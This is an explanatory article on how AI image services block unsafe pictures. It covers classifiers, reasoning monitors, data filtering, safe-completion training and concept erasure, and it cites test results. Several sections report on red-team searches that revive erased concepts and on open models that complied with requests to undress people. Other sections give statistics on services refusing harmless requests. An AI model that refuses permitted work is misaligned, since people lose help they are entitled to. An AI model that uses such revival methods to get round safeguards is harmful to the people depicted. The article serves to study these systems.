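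OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform a model that reasons from the policy. OpenAI warns that the written reasoning may include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given. A developer who reads it to find out why a request failed might be misled.

### How OpenAI's description has changed

OpenAI's descriptions of its image service show reasoning models taking over work from classifiers. The table compares what the company said about each stage in its system cards for March 2025, April 2026 and September 2026.

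| Stage | March 2025 | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request reaches the image system | Chat model may refuse | "Safety classifiers" | "LLM-based policy checks" |
| Text and pictures supplied to the image system | Text and image classifiers | Reasoning monitor | Reasoning monitor |
| Finished picture | Reasoning monitor and classifiers for child abuse material | Reasoning monitor | Reasoning monitor |

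An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind ChatGPT. In September OpenAI also said the monitor was trained to reason about "prompt intent", which it had not mentioned in April.

The change from "safety classifiers" to "LLM-based policy checks" may be only a change in wording, because the April checks may already have involved a language model. "Classifier" can refer to a job as well as a type of program, and OpenAI describes gpt-oss-safeguard, a language model that reasons in writing, as a model for "safety classification". The September card also refers to special-purpose "safety prompts" where the April card has "safety text classifiers". That wording is consistent with a general language model working from written instructions, though OpenAI does not publish the instructions.

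The September description covers Images 2.5. OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for that version, so some details may have changed again.

### What Google publishes

Google offers developers a comparable tool, ShieldGemma 2, a multimodal language model adapted for this one task. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* describes a model with 4 billion parameters that takes a generated or photographed image and returns a safety label for each of several policies. ROOST and OpenAI's guide groups the ShieldGemma family with models that have built-in definitions of unsafe content, as opposed to models that follow whatever policy a developer writes.

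Google reveals less about the checks in its own products. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, for a model that can edit video, mentions "advanced production filters" without explaining whether they score content, reason about a policy, or both. Google's chat model and image model are also harder to separate. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) places that image model in a family of reasoning models that handle text and pictures together, so the image model may also be able to answer in words. *IMPLICIT-Bench* recorded text replies from Nano Banana 2 to requests for pictures about race and religion.

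### Rules that people write and models apply

A policy check or a reasoning monitor involves both a rule and learned behaviour, because people write the policy and a model has learned to apply it.

Before releasing Images 2.0, OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to review pictures the model had made in response to dangerous requests. The expert judged a few of them accurate enough to help a novice. OpenAI then wrote a version of its biological safety policy specifically for images, and it uses the reasoning monitor to apply that policy to everything that enters or leaves the image system. People decided to prohibit such pictures, but the monitor has to judge whether a given diagram violates the policy, including diagrams the policy's writers never saw.

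Some rules would be very hard to enforce without a model that can interpret them. In 2025, for example, OpenAI allowed hateful symbols in a critical, educational or otherwise neutral context. A classifier can learn to recognise a swastika, but this rule depends on how the picture presents it.

The division also affects how a wrong refusal can be fixed. If the policy prohibits all pictures of wounded soldiers, the monitor applies it correctly by blocking the Waterloo picture, and OpenAI would have to change the policy. If the policy allows historical battles and the monitor blocks the picture anyway, the teacher gets the same refusal, but the policy may need a clearer example or the model may need more training.

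## Has the image model itself learned what not to draw?

Developers can also change the image model itself, so that it fails to produce a forbidden picture even when the request passes every check. Suppose three image services all fail to show the history teacher any wounded men at Waterloo. The first uses a model that was trained without pictures of wounds, so it cannot draw them. The second uses a model that learned what wounds look like but was later trained to be unlikely to draw them. It might still draw them on the tenth attempt, or if the prompt describes the scene differently. The third service's model draws the wounded men, but a separate check withholds the picture.

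If an output check misses a picture of wounds, the user sees it. This can't happen if the model never learned to draw wounds. But it is hard to prove that a model cannot draw something, because a failure may only mean that nobody has tried the right prompt.

### Removing pictures from the training data

The most direct way to stop a model learning to draw something is to leave it out of the training data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company did this for DALL·E 2, the predecessor of DALL·E 3, using classifiers to remove graphic violence and sexual content. OpenAI first trained each classifier on a few hundred examples that fitted the category and a few hundred that did not. It improved the classifiers by having people label images the classifiers were likely to get wrong, then ran them on hundreds of millions of captioned images.

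OpenAI set the filters' thresholds cautiously, because teaching a model something later is much easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the training data, and most of the removed pictures didn't break any rules.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit and graphic material, but it also drew fewer women. When asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew mostly men and the filtered copy drew almost only men. Filtering had also made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions, but the word "man" only 6% less frequent. OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may themselves have been biased.

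OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. In its example, a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Dogs now make up only a third of the collection, but counting each dog picture twice restores the balance. For the real data, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and used this weight:

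weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed the broad filters that removed sexual and violent pictures from the training data, and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This left more data to train on and reduced the model's bias against drawing women. It presumably also made the model better at drawing some of the things the other layers have to catch.

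A model may still be able to draw things that were filtered out of its training data. Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared that model with version 1.4 on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A nudity detector flagged 796 of the older model's pictures and 417 of the newer model's. Some explicit images may have got past the filter, and a model can also combine things it learned from permitted pictures.

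Removing duplicates can stop a model from copying its training pictures. OpenAI tested a forerunner of DALL·E 2 on 50,000 prompts from the training data and found a few hundred copies, almost all simple graphics with many near-duplicates in that data. It then removed the near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the data, and trained a new model, which produced no copies in the same test. Human judges slightly preferred the new model's pictures.

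### Steering a picture while the model draws it

The second attempt that DALL·E 3 could make after its classifier flagged a racy picture relied on a technique called classifier guidance. At each step of removing noise, the software also calculates which changes would raise or lower the classifier's score. In its general form, guidance away from racy content moves the unfinished picture x in this direction:

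∇ log p(x | prompt) − η ∇ log p(racy | x)

The symbol ∇ (a gradient) stands for the direction that increases a quantity fastest. The first term makes the picture fit the prompt better. The second is the direction that would raise the classifier's raciness score, so subtracting it lowers that score. The number η sets how strongly the second term affects the picture. OpenAI describes its algorithm as custom-made, so the details may differ.

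This steering does not change what the image model has learned. Without the classifier, it would make suggestive pictures as often as before.

### Training a model to find a safe answer

Safe completion changes the model's own behaviour. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5, a chat model, to use it. The tests were all on text, but the training reward is easy to illustrate with a picture.

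Under the older method, the model earned a reward for correctly deciding whether to refuse. With safe completion, one model scores how well the answer follows the safety policy (s) and another scores how helpful it is (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is:

r = h × s

Suppose a policy forbids visible wounds and the teacher asks for the wounded men of Waterloo. The scores below are invented.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
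|---|---|---|---|
| Picture with graphic wounds | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal with no explanation | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal that offers a tamer scene | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Picture of smoke, flags and horses | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Multiplying the scores favours the picture of smoke and flags, because it is allowed and useful to the teacher, whereas a reward for correct refusal would favour both refusals over it. A minor violation gets a safety score between 0 and 1, so the penalty grows with severity.

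Before this stage, OpenAI trains the model on examples of three responses: a full answer, a limited answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests an alternative. To make the examples, OpenAI gives a reasoning model the written policy and has it answer each request, and a second model discards the unsafe answers. The new model learns from the remaining answers without seeing the policy.

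This method depends less on guessing the user's intent. Yuan and colleagues describe two requests for the same technical information about igniting fireworks material. OpenAI's o3, which had learned to refuse, fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the other. GPT-5 withheld the dangerous detail even when the request was neutral, and offered general help instead.

The researchers also compared two otherwise matched models on about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts related to safety. The one trained for safe completion was safer when the user's purpose was unclear and about as safe when the purpose was plainly harmful. On the plainly harmful prompts, its safe answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. It did slightly worse on harmful requests about illegal activity, though the researchers thought the extra failures were probably less serious. Human reviewers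 compared the two models on 2,000 prompts and judged the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the other model more helpful 30% of the time.

OpenAI uses safe completion in the thinking mode of Images 2.0, while its instant mode more often draws the forbidden picture and relies on other layers to block it. The company credits "the thinking model" with turning requests into safe ones but does not explain whether that model writes a safer prompt or the image model departs from the prompt it receives. In the first case, the image model may still be able to draw the original request. The system card does not mention training-data filters or concept erasure, so outsiders cannot tell how much the image model itself has learned to avoid.

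### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure retrains a finished image model to remove a particular concept, such as "nudity" or "Van Gogh", from the pictures it makes. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a method introduced by Gandikota and colleagues, needs only the concept's name and no example pictures.

At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise in the unfinished picture. The prompt changes this prediction, and the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt shows which way the prompt pulls the picture. Software normally exaggerates this difference to make the picture fit the prompt more closely. ESD trains the model to go in the opposite direction when the prompt contains the erased concept:

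ε_new(x, c, t) ← ε_old(x, t) − η[ε_old(x, c, t) − ε_old(x, t)]

Here x is the unfinished picture, t is the step and c is the concept. ε_old is the noise predicted by a frozen copy of the original model, and ε_new is the prediction of the model in training. The arrow means training moves the left side towards the right side, and η sets the strength of the erasure.

A real prediction contains thousands of numbers, but this example uses one. If the original model predicts 0.5 without a prompt and 0.8 for "Van Gogh", the name adds 0.3. With η = 1, the new model learns to predict 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for "Van Gogh". The name now moves the picture away from Van Gogh's style instead of towards it. Gandikota and colleagues trained each model this way for 1,000 small updates.

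The result depends on which part of the model is retrained. ESD-x changes only the parts that connect the prompt to the picture. It suits removing an artist's style because it acts mainly when the prompt names the artist. ESD-u changes the remaining parts, which suits removing nudity because nudity can appear even when nobody asks for it. On the 4,703 prompts, ESD-u cut the number of pictures flagged for nudity from 796 to 134, compared with 417 for the model trained on filtered data.

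Erasing everyday objects did more damage. Gandikota and colleagues made ten models, each with one object erased, and used a classifier to check the pictures. On average, recognition of the erased object fell from 78.2% of pictures to 12.6%, but recognition of the other nine objects also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing the French horn almost eliminated recognition of it but reduced recognition of the other objects to 49.4%. Churches were harder to remove, as the edited model sometimes left out the crosses but still drew the building.

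### Is the concept gone or only harder to reach?

Gandikota and colleagues wrote that users could not get round the erasure even with access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Two of them, Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, later helped to test that idea in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025). The paper distinguishes between methods that steer a model away from a concept and methods that destroy its ability to draw the concept. The researchers tested seven methods on ten objects and three art styles, first with ordinary prompts and then with a computer search for inputs that would bring the concept back.

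The table shows, for four of the methods, the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the concept less likely. During training, STEREO looks for ways to revive the concept and then trains the model to resist them.

| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompts | Erased concept, after the search | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
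| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All four methods appear to have worked when tested with ordinary prompts. The search shows that ESD-x mostly broke the link between the concept's name and its appearance, as one might expect from a method that changes only how the model uses the prompt. STEREO and gradient ascent resisted the search much better, but they also did the most damage to unrelated concepts.

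Even the stronger methods left some traces of the erased concept, and a method that passed one test could fail another. A different search revived the concept in 6.5% of the pictures from the gradient ascent model. When STEREO's model finished pictures that the original model had started, the classifier recognised the concept in up to 21.2% of them.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, identified the internal signals that accompanied a concept in the original model. They then added those signals to the edited model while it generated images, without changing its weights or the prompt. They tested six erasure methods and 13 concepts.

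Objects and nudity often reappeared. Bicycles returned in every test picture for four of the five methods, and nudity in 48% to 77% of pictures, depending on the method. Random signals of similar size rarely had this effect. Most art styles and copyrighted characters were harder to recover, and Pikachu reappeared in at most 25% of pictures. Shi and colleagues ran two versions of the test and reported the stronger result for each case, so these figures may be somewhat high.

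The added signals came from the original model, so they may have supplied some of the missing knowledge. Some pictures also contained only a texture or part of the concept. Still, the test shows that many edited models could use information about a concept that no longer appeared in their ordinary output. The low figures for Pikachu do not prove that the model has forgotten the character, because another test might recover it.

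Newer methods still differ in how much they damage the rest of the model. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports an average erasure score of 96.83% for its method, CeFlune, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The model's score for how well pictures match their prompts fell slightly, from 25.75 to 24.57. Another method, SAeUron, scored 100% for erasure, but the prompt-matching score dropped to 14.07.

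### When users can run the model themselves

Whether OpenAI's image model could draw something under laboratory conditions matters little to most ChatGPT users, because they cannot change its weights or switch off the monitor that inspects its pictures. But anyone can run or alter an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights.

A filter that comes with the weights, such as the early Stable Diffusion safety checker, is a separate program, so users can run the model without it. Removing a tendency in the weights takes more work because somebody has to retrain the model. This difference was a large part of the case for concept erasure.

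Retraining is not a very high barrier, though. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small amount of retraining restored erased behaviour, and people already share altered image models online. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) studied thousands of downloadable model variants on Hugging Face and Civitai to see how easy it had become to get tools for making deepfakes of identifiable people.

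Many popular open models can be misused with even less effort. For its investigation *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European non-profit AI Forensics tested the models behind nine of the highest-ranked image-editing apps on Hugging Face. It gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and one direct request to undress them, and seven of the nine complied.

The seven successes show that those models could make such pictures and that no safeguard stopped them. The test does not show why the other two did not make them, and a single request cannot show how often a model would comply. Only 3% of the apps that AI Forensics audited showed any sign of checking finished pictures. IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* contrasts the models with ChatGPT and Gemini, which have safeguards designed to block these requests.

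AI Forensics also set up its own apps, which recorded requests without making any pictures. The apps received more than 1,000 prompts in a week, and 73% were sexual. In 83% of those, the user tried to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Nearly 7% of requests targeted a minor.

People can use these models in a web browser without downloading anything, through apps that Hugging Face hosts and calls Spaces. In a letter dated two days after the investigation appeared, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cited the seven successes and questioned what Hugging Face was doing to protect women and children. The company's rules already prohibited sexual images of people made without their consent. Paul Bouchaud, who led the research, said that developers could choose whether to add safeguards and that many had not. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests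 whether an app can make such images. A hosting company could use it to find these apps without retraining any of the models.

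## How much does each layer stop, and how much does it block by mistake?

OpenAI has published test results for several versions of its image service. Three of these tests measure how much the layers stop, but they count different things, so their headline percentages are not directly comparable.

### What the chat model added in 2025

When OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, it reported each test result with and without the chat model's refusals. The results without them covered only the checks around the image model, which could block a request or a finished picture. The difference between the two results is what the chat model added to those checks.

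OpenAI tested for unsafe results, where the system produced something the policy forbids, and for over-refusals. Red-teamers, people recruited to attack the system, held thousands of conversations that OpenAI turned into an automatic test. OpenAI also tested the system on thousands of synthetic conversations it generated from its own policies, and on text prompts it collected to reflect real use.

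| Test material | Unsafe results, checks only | Unsafe results, chat model added | Over-refusals, checks only | Over-refusals, chat model added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team conversations | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic prompts | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

In the red-team test, the chat model's refusals removed about a third of the remaining unsafe results but more than doubled over-refusals. With realistic prompts, each rate changed by only 0.3 percentage points.

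Two changes of 0.3 percentage points can affect very different numbers of requests. Suppose 1,000 of every 100,000 requests break the rules, and the first rate applies to those while the second applies to the other 99,000. The chat model would then prevent 3 more unsafe pictures and wrongly refuse 297 more requests. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful the 3 pictures are.

Unsafe results were most common with the realistic prompts, even though attackers had not written them. OpenAI does not explain this, but it drew the prompts from across its safety categories, so they may have included more sensitive requests than people usually make. The 7% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often everyday pictures break the rules.

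The chat model made the most difference to violent, abusive and hateful pictures. On 1,266 red-team examples in that category, unsafe results fell from 8.6% to 4.8%, while over-refusals rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. On 364 examples involving erotic content, unsafe results fell from 2.9% to 2.1%, and over-refusals rose from 8.8% to 11.6%. The history teacher's request for wounded men at Waterloo belongs to the first category, where the chat model added the most over-refusals. OpenAI acknowledged that harmful gore was hard to distinguish clearly from violence shown for educational or documentary purposes.

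These results do not show how much the chat model would stop by itself. It may have refused many requests that the later checks would have blocked anyway, and the comparison leaves those out.

### Blocking a picture or never drawing it

In its April 2026 test of Images 2.0, OpenAI measured how often the image system draws a forbidden picture separately from how often a check catches it. The earlier figures combine the two. OpenAI wrote 3,112 adversarial prompts, which are designed to produce pictures that break its policy. An automatic grader decided whether each resulting picture was a violation, using the consensus of ten judgements. OpenAI then measured whether a check on the prompt or on the finished picture would have caught each violation.

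OpenAI did this for both instant and thinking modes. Thinking mode produced so few violations at first that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect more. The middle rows of this table are calculated from OpenAI's published totals.

| Result | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures made | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both checks | 469 | 173 |
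| Caught only by the picture check | 129 | 184 |
| Caught only by the prompt check | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Share of violations caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed violations as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The share of unsafe pictures that would reach users is the share that break the policy multiplied by the share of those that the checks miss:

Instant mode: 0.220 × 0.039 ≈ 0.009

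Thinking mode: 0.067 × 0.125 ≈ 0.008

The two modes get almost the same result, but instant mode does so mainly by blocking and thinking mode mainly by not drawing. The gap between 0.9% and 0.8% is too small to show that either mode is safer.

The checks caught a smaller share of violations in thinking mode, possibly because thinking mode avoided the obvious violations and those that remained were harder to catch. The prompt check caught 77.2% of violations in instant mode but only 47.8% in thinking mode, which would fit this explanation if the remaining violations came mostly from innocent-looking prompts. OpenAI did not test this explanation.

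In instant mode, the picture check also caught most of what the prompt check caught. Without the prompt check, though, missed violations would have risen from 27 to 87 in instant mode and from 58 to 107 in thinking mode.

This test doesn't measure over-refusal. OpenAI measured the checks only on pictures that the grader had judged to be violations, so a check that blocked every request would have scored 100%. The ten judgements also came from the same grader, so repeating them can even out random errors but not a mistake the grader makes every time.

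### The balance depends on the subject

For Images 2.5, OpenAI sorted adversarial prompts by whether the user saw a safe picture, the user saw an unsafe picture, or the service blocked the request or picture. It tested two models, Flare and Sunburst. Flare is faster and Sunburst is more precise, according to PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*.

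| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0, for comparison | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

Both new models produced safe pictures more often than Images 2.0, by a statistically significant margin. The differences in how often the models produced unsafe pictures were not statistically significant, so they could be due to chance. Images 2.0 also did worse on this test than in April, when at most 0.9% of its pictures were missed violations. The test had changed since then, so comparing the April figures with those for Images 2.5 would not show whether the service had improved.

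The overall figures conceal large differences between subjects. These are the results for Sunburst.

| Subject | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Other, including religious figures | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
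| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |

The service almost always blocked the request or the picture when the content was sexual, but it usually produced a safe picture when the content was political. OpenAI gives no reason for the difference. A sexual request may be harder to turn into a harmless picture than a misleading political one.

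The overall result therefore depends on the mix of prompts. With the same service, a test split equally between sexual and political prompts would have given about 50% safe pictures and 49% blocks.

The zero for extremism is weak evidence because it may come from only 39 prompts. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in each category, but the extremism percentages match a set of that size. A system that failed on 5% of such prompts would have about a one in seven chance of showing no failures in 39. The percentages for sexual content match a set of 193 prompts, which would mean Sunburst showed one unsafe picture and Images 2.0 showed four.

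OpenAI's "Unsafe Generation Blocked" category includes any adversarial prompt that the safeguards blocked, even though some of those prompts might have led to harmless pictures. When a check stops a request before the image model runs, there is no picture to judge.

A safe picture also does not prove that the image model has learned to avoid forbidden content. Another model may have rewritten the prompt, the image model may have misinterpreted it, or the prompt may have been a weak attack. In the April test, 78% of the pictures from instant mode did not break the policy, even though OpenAI attributes the training that makes requests safe only to thinking mode. Evidently, many prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures fail even when nothing blocks them.

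OpenAI warns that its automatic labels may contain errors and that its findings apply to a fixed set of prompts. Real attackers can adapt after each refusal, and ordinary users rarely send prompts like these. The figures also predate Images 2.6.

### How often do harmless requests fail?

Neither the April nor the September test measures over-refusal, so the evidence on newer systems comes mostly from outside researchers. The largest of their tests, *OVERT*, covers older systems. It compared five services, including two ways of using DALL·E 3, on harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

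The researchers started with harmless questions that chat models tend to refuse and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn them into image requests. They wrote new prompts where the originals were too mild. Gemini then removed any prompts it classified as harmful. People who checked samples of the rest agreed that more than 92% in each category were harmless.

The researchers then sent each prompt eight times to Chameleon, a model from Meta, and kept those it refused often. The final prompts were therefore much more likely to cause refusals than ordinary requests. Each service received 200 harmless prompts in each of nine categories, except DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, which received 100. The researchers also made a harmful counterpart for most of the prompts.

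| Service | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless violent prompts refused | Harmful violent prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 34.0% | 69.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro (Black Forest Labs) | 35.9% | 54.6% | 86.5% | 97.0% |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 29.1% | 48.6% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| DALL·E 3 for developers | 18.5% | 57.2% | 15.0% | 53.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

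Services that responded more safely to harmful prompts generally refused more harmless ones too. The rank correlation was 0.898, where 1 would mean that the results ranked in the same order on both measures. But DALL·E 3 for developers did better than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro on both counts, refusing more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones.

FLUX1.1 Pro barely distinguished between harmless and harmful violence. The researchers had set its filter to the strictest level and attribute its refusals to a check on finished pictures. Stable Diffusion, by contrast, let almost all the violent prompts through. Its checker mainly looked for sexual content, as did the checker in the early version that Rando and colleagues examined.

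The two DALL·E 3 rows show that the surrounding service can matter more than the image model. ChatGPT refused 51.7% of the harmless prompts, while the developer service refused 18.5%. *OVERT* suggests that OpenAI used stricter filters for the general public. ChatGPT's chat model may also have refused some requests, and the test cannot separate its refusals from those of the filters.

Some refusals looked close to arbitrary. Among prompts about illegal activities, ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless ones and 67% of the harmful ones. FLUX1.1 Pro also refused more of the harmless prompts, by a wider margin. One harmless prompt, for a video game scene about planning drug-smuggling routes, was refused, while its harmful counterpart, a realistic scene of smugglers doing the same thing, was accepted.

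The researchers also tried having Gemini rewrite the harmless prompts. For illegal activities, Imagen 3's refusals fell from 48% to 2%, but people judged that only 44% of the rewrites kept the original meaning, so users may not get the picture they asked for.

*OVERT* applied one definition of "harmless" to every service, so some of these refusals may have followed the provider's own policy. Those refusals would not count as over-refusals in the sense used here, though users still would not get the picture.

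Newer systems also refuse harmless requests. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which compares AI tools for designing interactive stories, asked GPT Image 2 for a map of an escape from a mental hospital, and the model refused. One example isn't enough to estimate the rate, but OpenAI's users make 4 billion pictures a week, so even one wrong refusal for every thousand pictures would mean 4 million wrong refusals a week.

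### Do some groups get more refusals?

Google's Nano Banana 2 refused a high share of the prompts in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, mostly those about race, religion and profession, which raises the question of uneven treatment. The prompts were meant to be neutral, such as one for a person serving meals at a charity event. But they came from a collection of known stereotypes, and the researchers kept only those that tended to produce stereotyped pictures in another model. The refusal rate for everyday requests may therefore be much lower.

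The test compared subjects with one another, so it doesn't show whether a request about one race was more likely to fail than the same request about another.

*Physiognomy Revisited* tested that more directly by changing only the group named in the request. The researchers took 1,002 AI-generated faces and asked for eight versions of each, combining one of four ethnic groups with the word "gay" or "straight". OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini still refused 1,896 of the 8,016 requests (about 24%) after five tries, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused five requests.

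Requests that named Asian or Hispanic people drew more refusals than those that named Black or White people. OpenAI's refusal rate also ranged from 16.6% to 29.9% depending on which of three collections the uploaded face came from, although the requests were worded the same.

These refusals may not have been mistakes, since changing a face to make it "look gay" relies on stereotypes and a provider could reasonably refuse every such request. Both companies' models consistently declined to say whether a person in a photograph was gay, and refused about nine times in ten to say which of two people was more likely to be gay. Yet Gemini almost always made the altered pictures, and OpenAI's model usually did. A policy against such pictures would justify refusing all eight versions, but it would not explain why the refusal rate depended on the group.

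## How are refusals over copyright, artists and real people decided?

Suppose the history teacher asks for a classroom poster of Mickey Mouse dressed as Napoleon at Waterloo, with nobody hurt. The request would pass a violence check and the poster is unlikely to harm anyone, but the service may still refuse because Disney might object. Requests for an artist's style or a picture of a real person raise a similar difficulty, because they also involve the interests of people outside the conversation.

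### Why copyright is hard to filter

A classifier can learn to recognise Mickey Mouse, but that isn't enough to decide whether a user may have a picture of him. The Mickey of the 1928 film *Steamboat Willie* has been in the public domain in the United States since January 2024, so anyone there may draw him. Later versions are still in copyright. Similarly, anyone may draw the Snow White of the Brothers Grimm, but not the one Disney designed for its 1937 film. To respect these differences, a check would have to tell the versions apart and know which country's law applied.

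Permission is even harder to judge, because the picture doesn't show it. Disney is testing AI-made lyric videos for its own songs, starting with one from *Hercules*, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney has fought AI firms over copyright* (2026). It is using a startup called OpenArt, which lets businesses choose among several companies' models, including Google's video model, Veo. Disney can approve a picture of its Hercules, but another OpenArt customer would have no right to sell an identical picture made with the same model.

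Training a model only on pictures that people have agreed to share does not necessarily prevent it from drawing copyrighted characters. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a test of CommonCanvas-XL-C, a model trained only on photographs with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. The model drew recognisable versions of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man. According to the paper, the training collection contains no copyrighted imagery of such characters, but the paper also shows pictures of three of the four from that collection. This may be because a photographer can license a picture of a costume or a toy without owning the character.

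### Characters that appear without their names

A blocklist of characters' names works less well when people don't use the names. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how often models drew 50 popular characters, such as Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. An OpenAI model that can interpret pictures judged whether each character was recognisable, with 82.5% accuracy.

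An open model called Playground v2.5 drew about 30 of the 50 characters when the prompt named them, and about 24 when the prompt gave only a 60-word description. Sometimes two ordinary words were enough. The prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario, so somebody who wanted a plumber for their own game could get Mario by accident. The words most likely to produce a character were generally those that often appeared with its name in a large public collection of picture captions. The models had probably learned the association from captions like these.

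DALL·E 3 refused requests that named characters, but some descriptions still produced the characters. To test how much prompt rewriting helps, He and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite prompts using DALL·E's instructions, then sent the results to Playground v2.5. The number of recognisable characters fell from about 30 to about 14. The method often failed because the rewritten prompts still described the character. Mario's, for example, left out his name but kept the moustache, red cap and blue overalls.

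The researchers then added a negative prompt, a list of things that the software steers the picture away from. The number fell to about 4 when they combined the rewriting with a negative prompt containing the character's name and ten associated words. The pictures still matched the general idea of the request. Another model estimated the probability that each picture showed, for example, "a cartoon mouse", and the average was 0.75 with no protection and 0.81 with both methods.

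The result is promising, but the service must first identify which character to avoid, and He and colleagues mostly assumed that it had. The method also doesn't account for whether a use is permitted. A negative prompt containing "Mickey Mouse" would probably also steer the picture away from the 1928 version, which is in the public domain in the United States.

### A test of 14 models in 2026

For *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,809 prompts about 201 fictional characters, celebrities and company logos, and sent them to 14 models in March 2026. Some prompts gave the name and others only described the appearance. The researchers work for Sony, which owns film and game characters and so has an interest in the subject.

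The table shows nine of the models. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Refused | Recognisable character, person or logo | Other picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan Image G2 (Amazon) | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 37% | 14% | 49% |
| Gen-4 Image (Runway) | 31% | 19% | 50% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 16% | 40% | 44% |
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 11% | 18% | 71% |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 11% | 45% | 44% |
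| Imagen 4 (Google) | 5% | 49% | 46% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (Stability AI) | 1% | 41% | 58% |
| FLUX.1-dev, run locally (Black Forest Labs) | 0% | 34% | 66% |

These percentages are approximate because a model judged the pictures, and it was right only 67.7% of the time in an earlier test on 14,809 images. It tended to find recognisable content where there was none. Showing a recognisable character also doesn't necessarily infringe copyright, because infringement is a legal question.

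The three strictest models refused about 80% of the prompts that gave a name, but they refused descriptions much less often. Most of the named prompts they accepted were for logos. Hoag and colleagues suggest that the companies combine name blocklists with classifiers that check finished pictures. A blocklist alone could not explain why Titan Image G2 refused 29% of the shorter descriptions and 42% of the longer ones. But the services returned only a general error code, so the researchers could not tell which check had caused a refusal.

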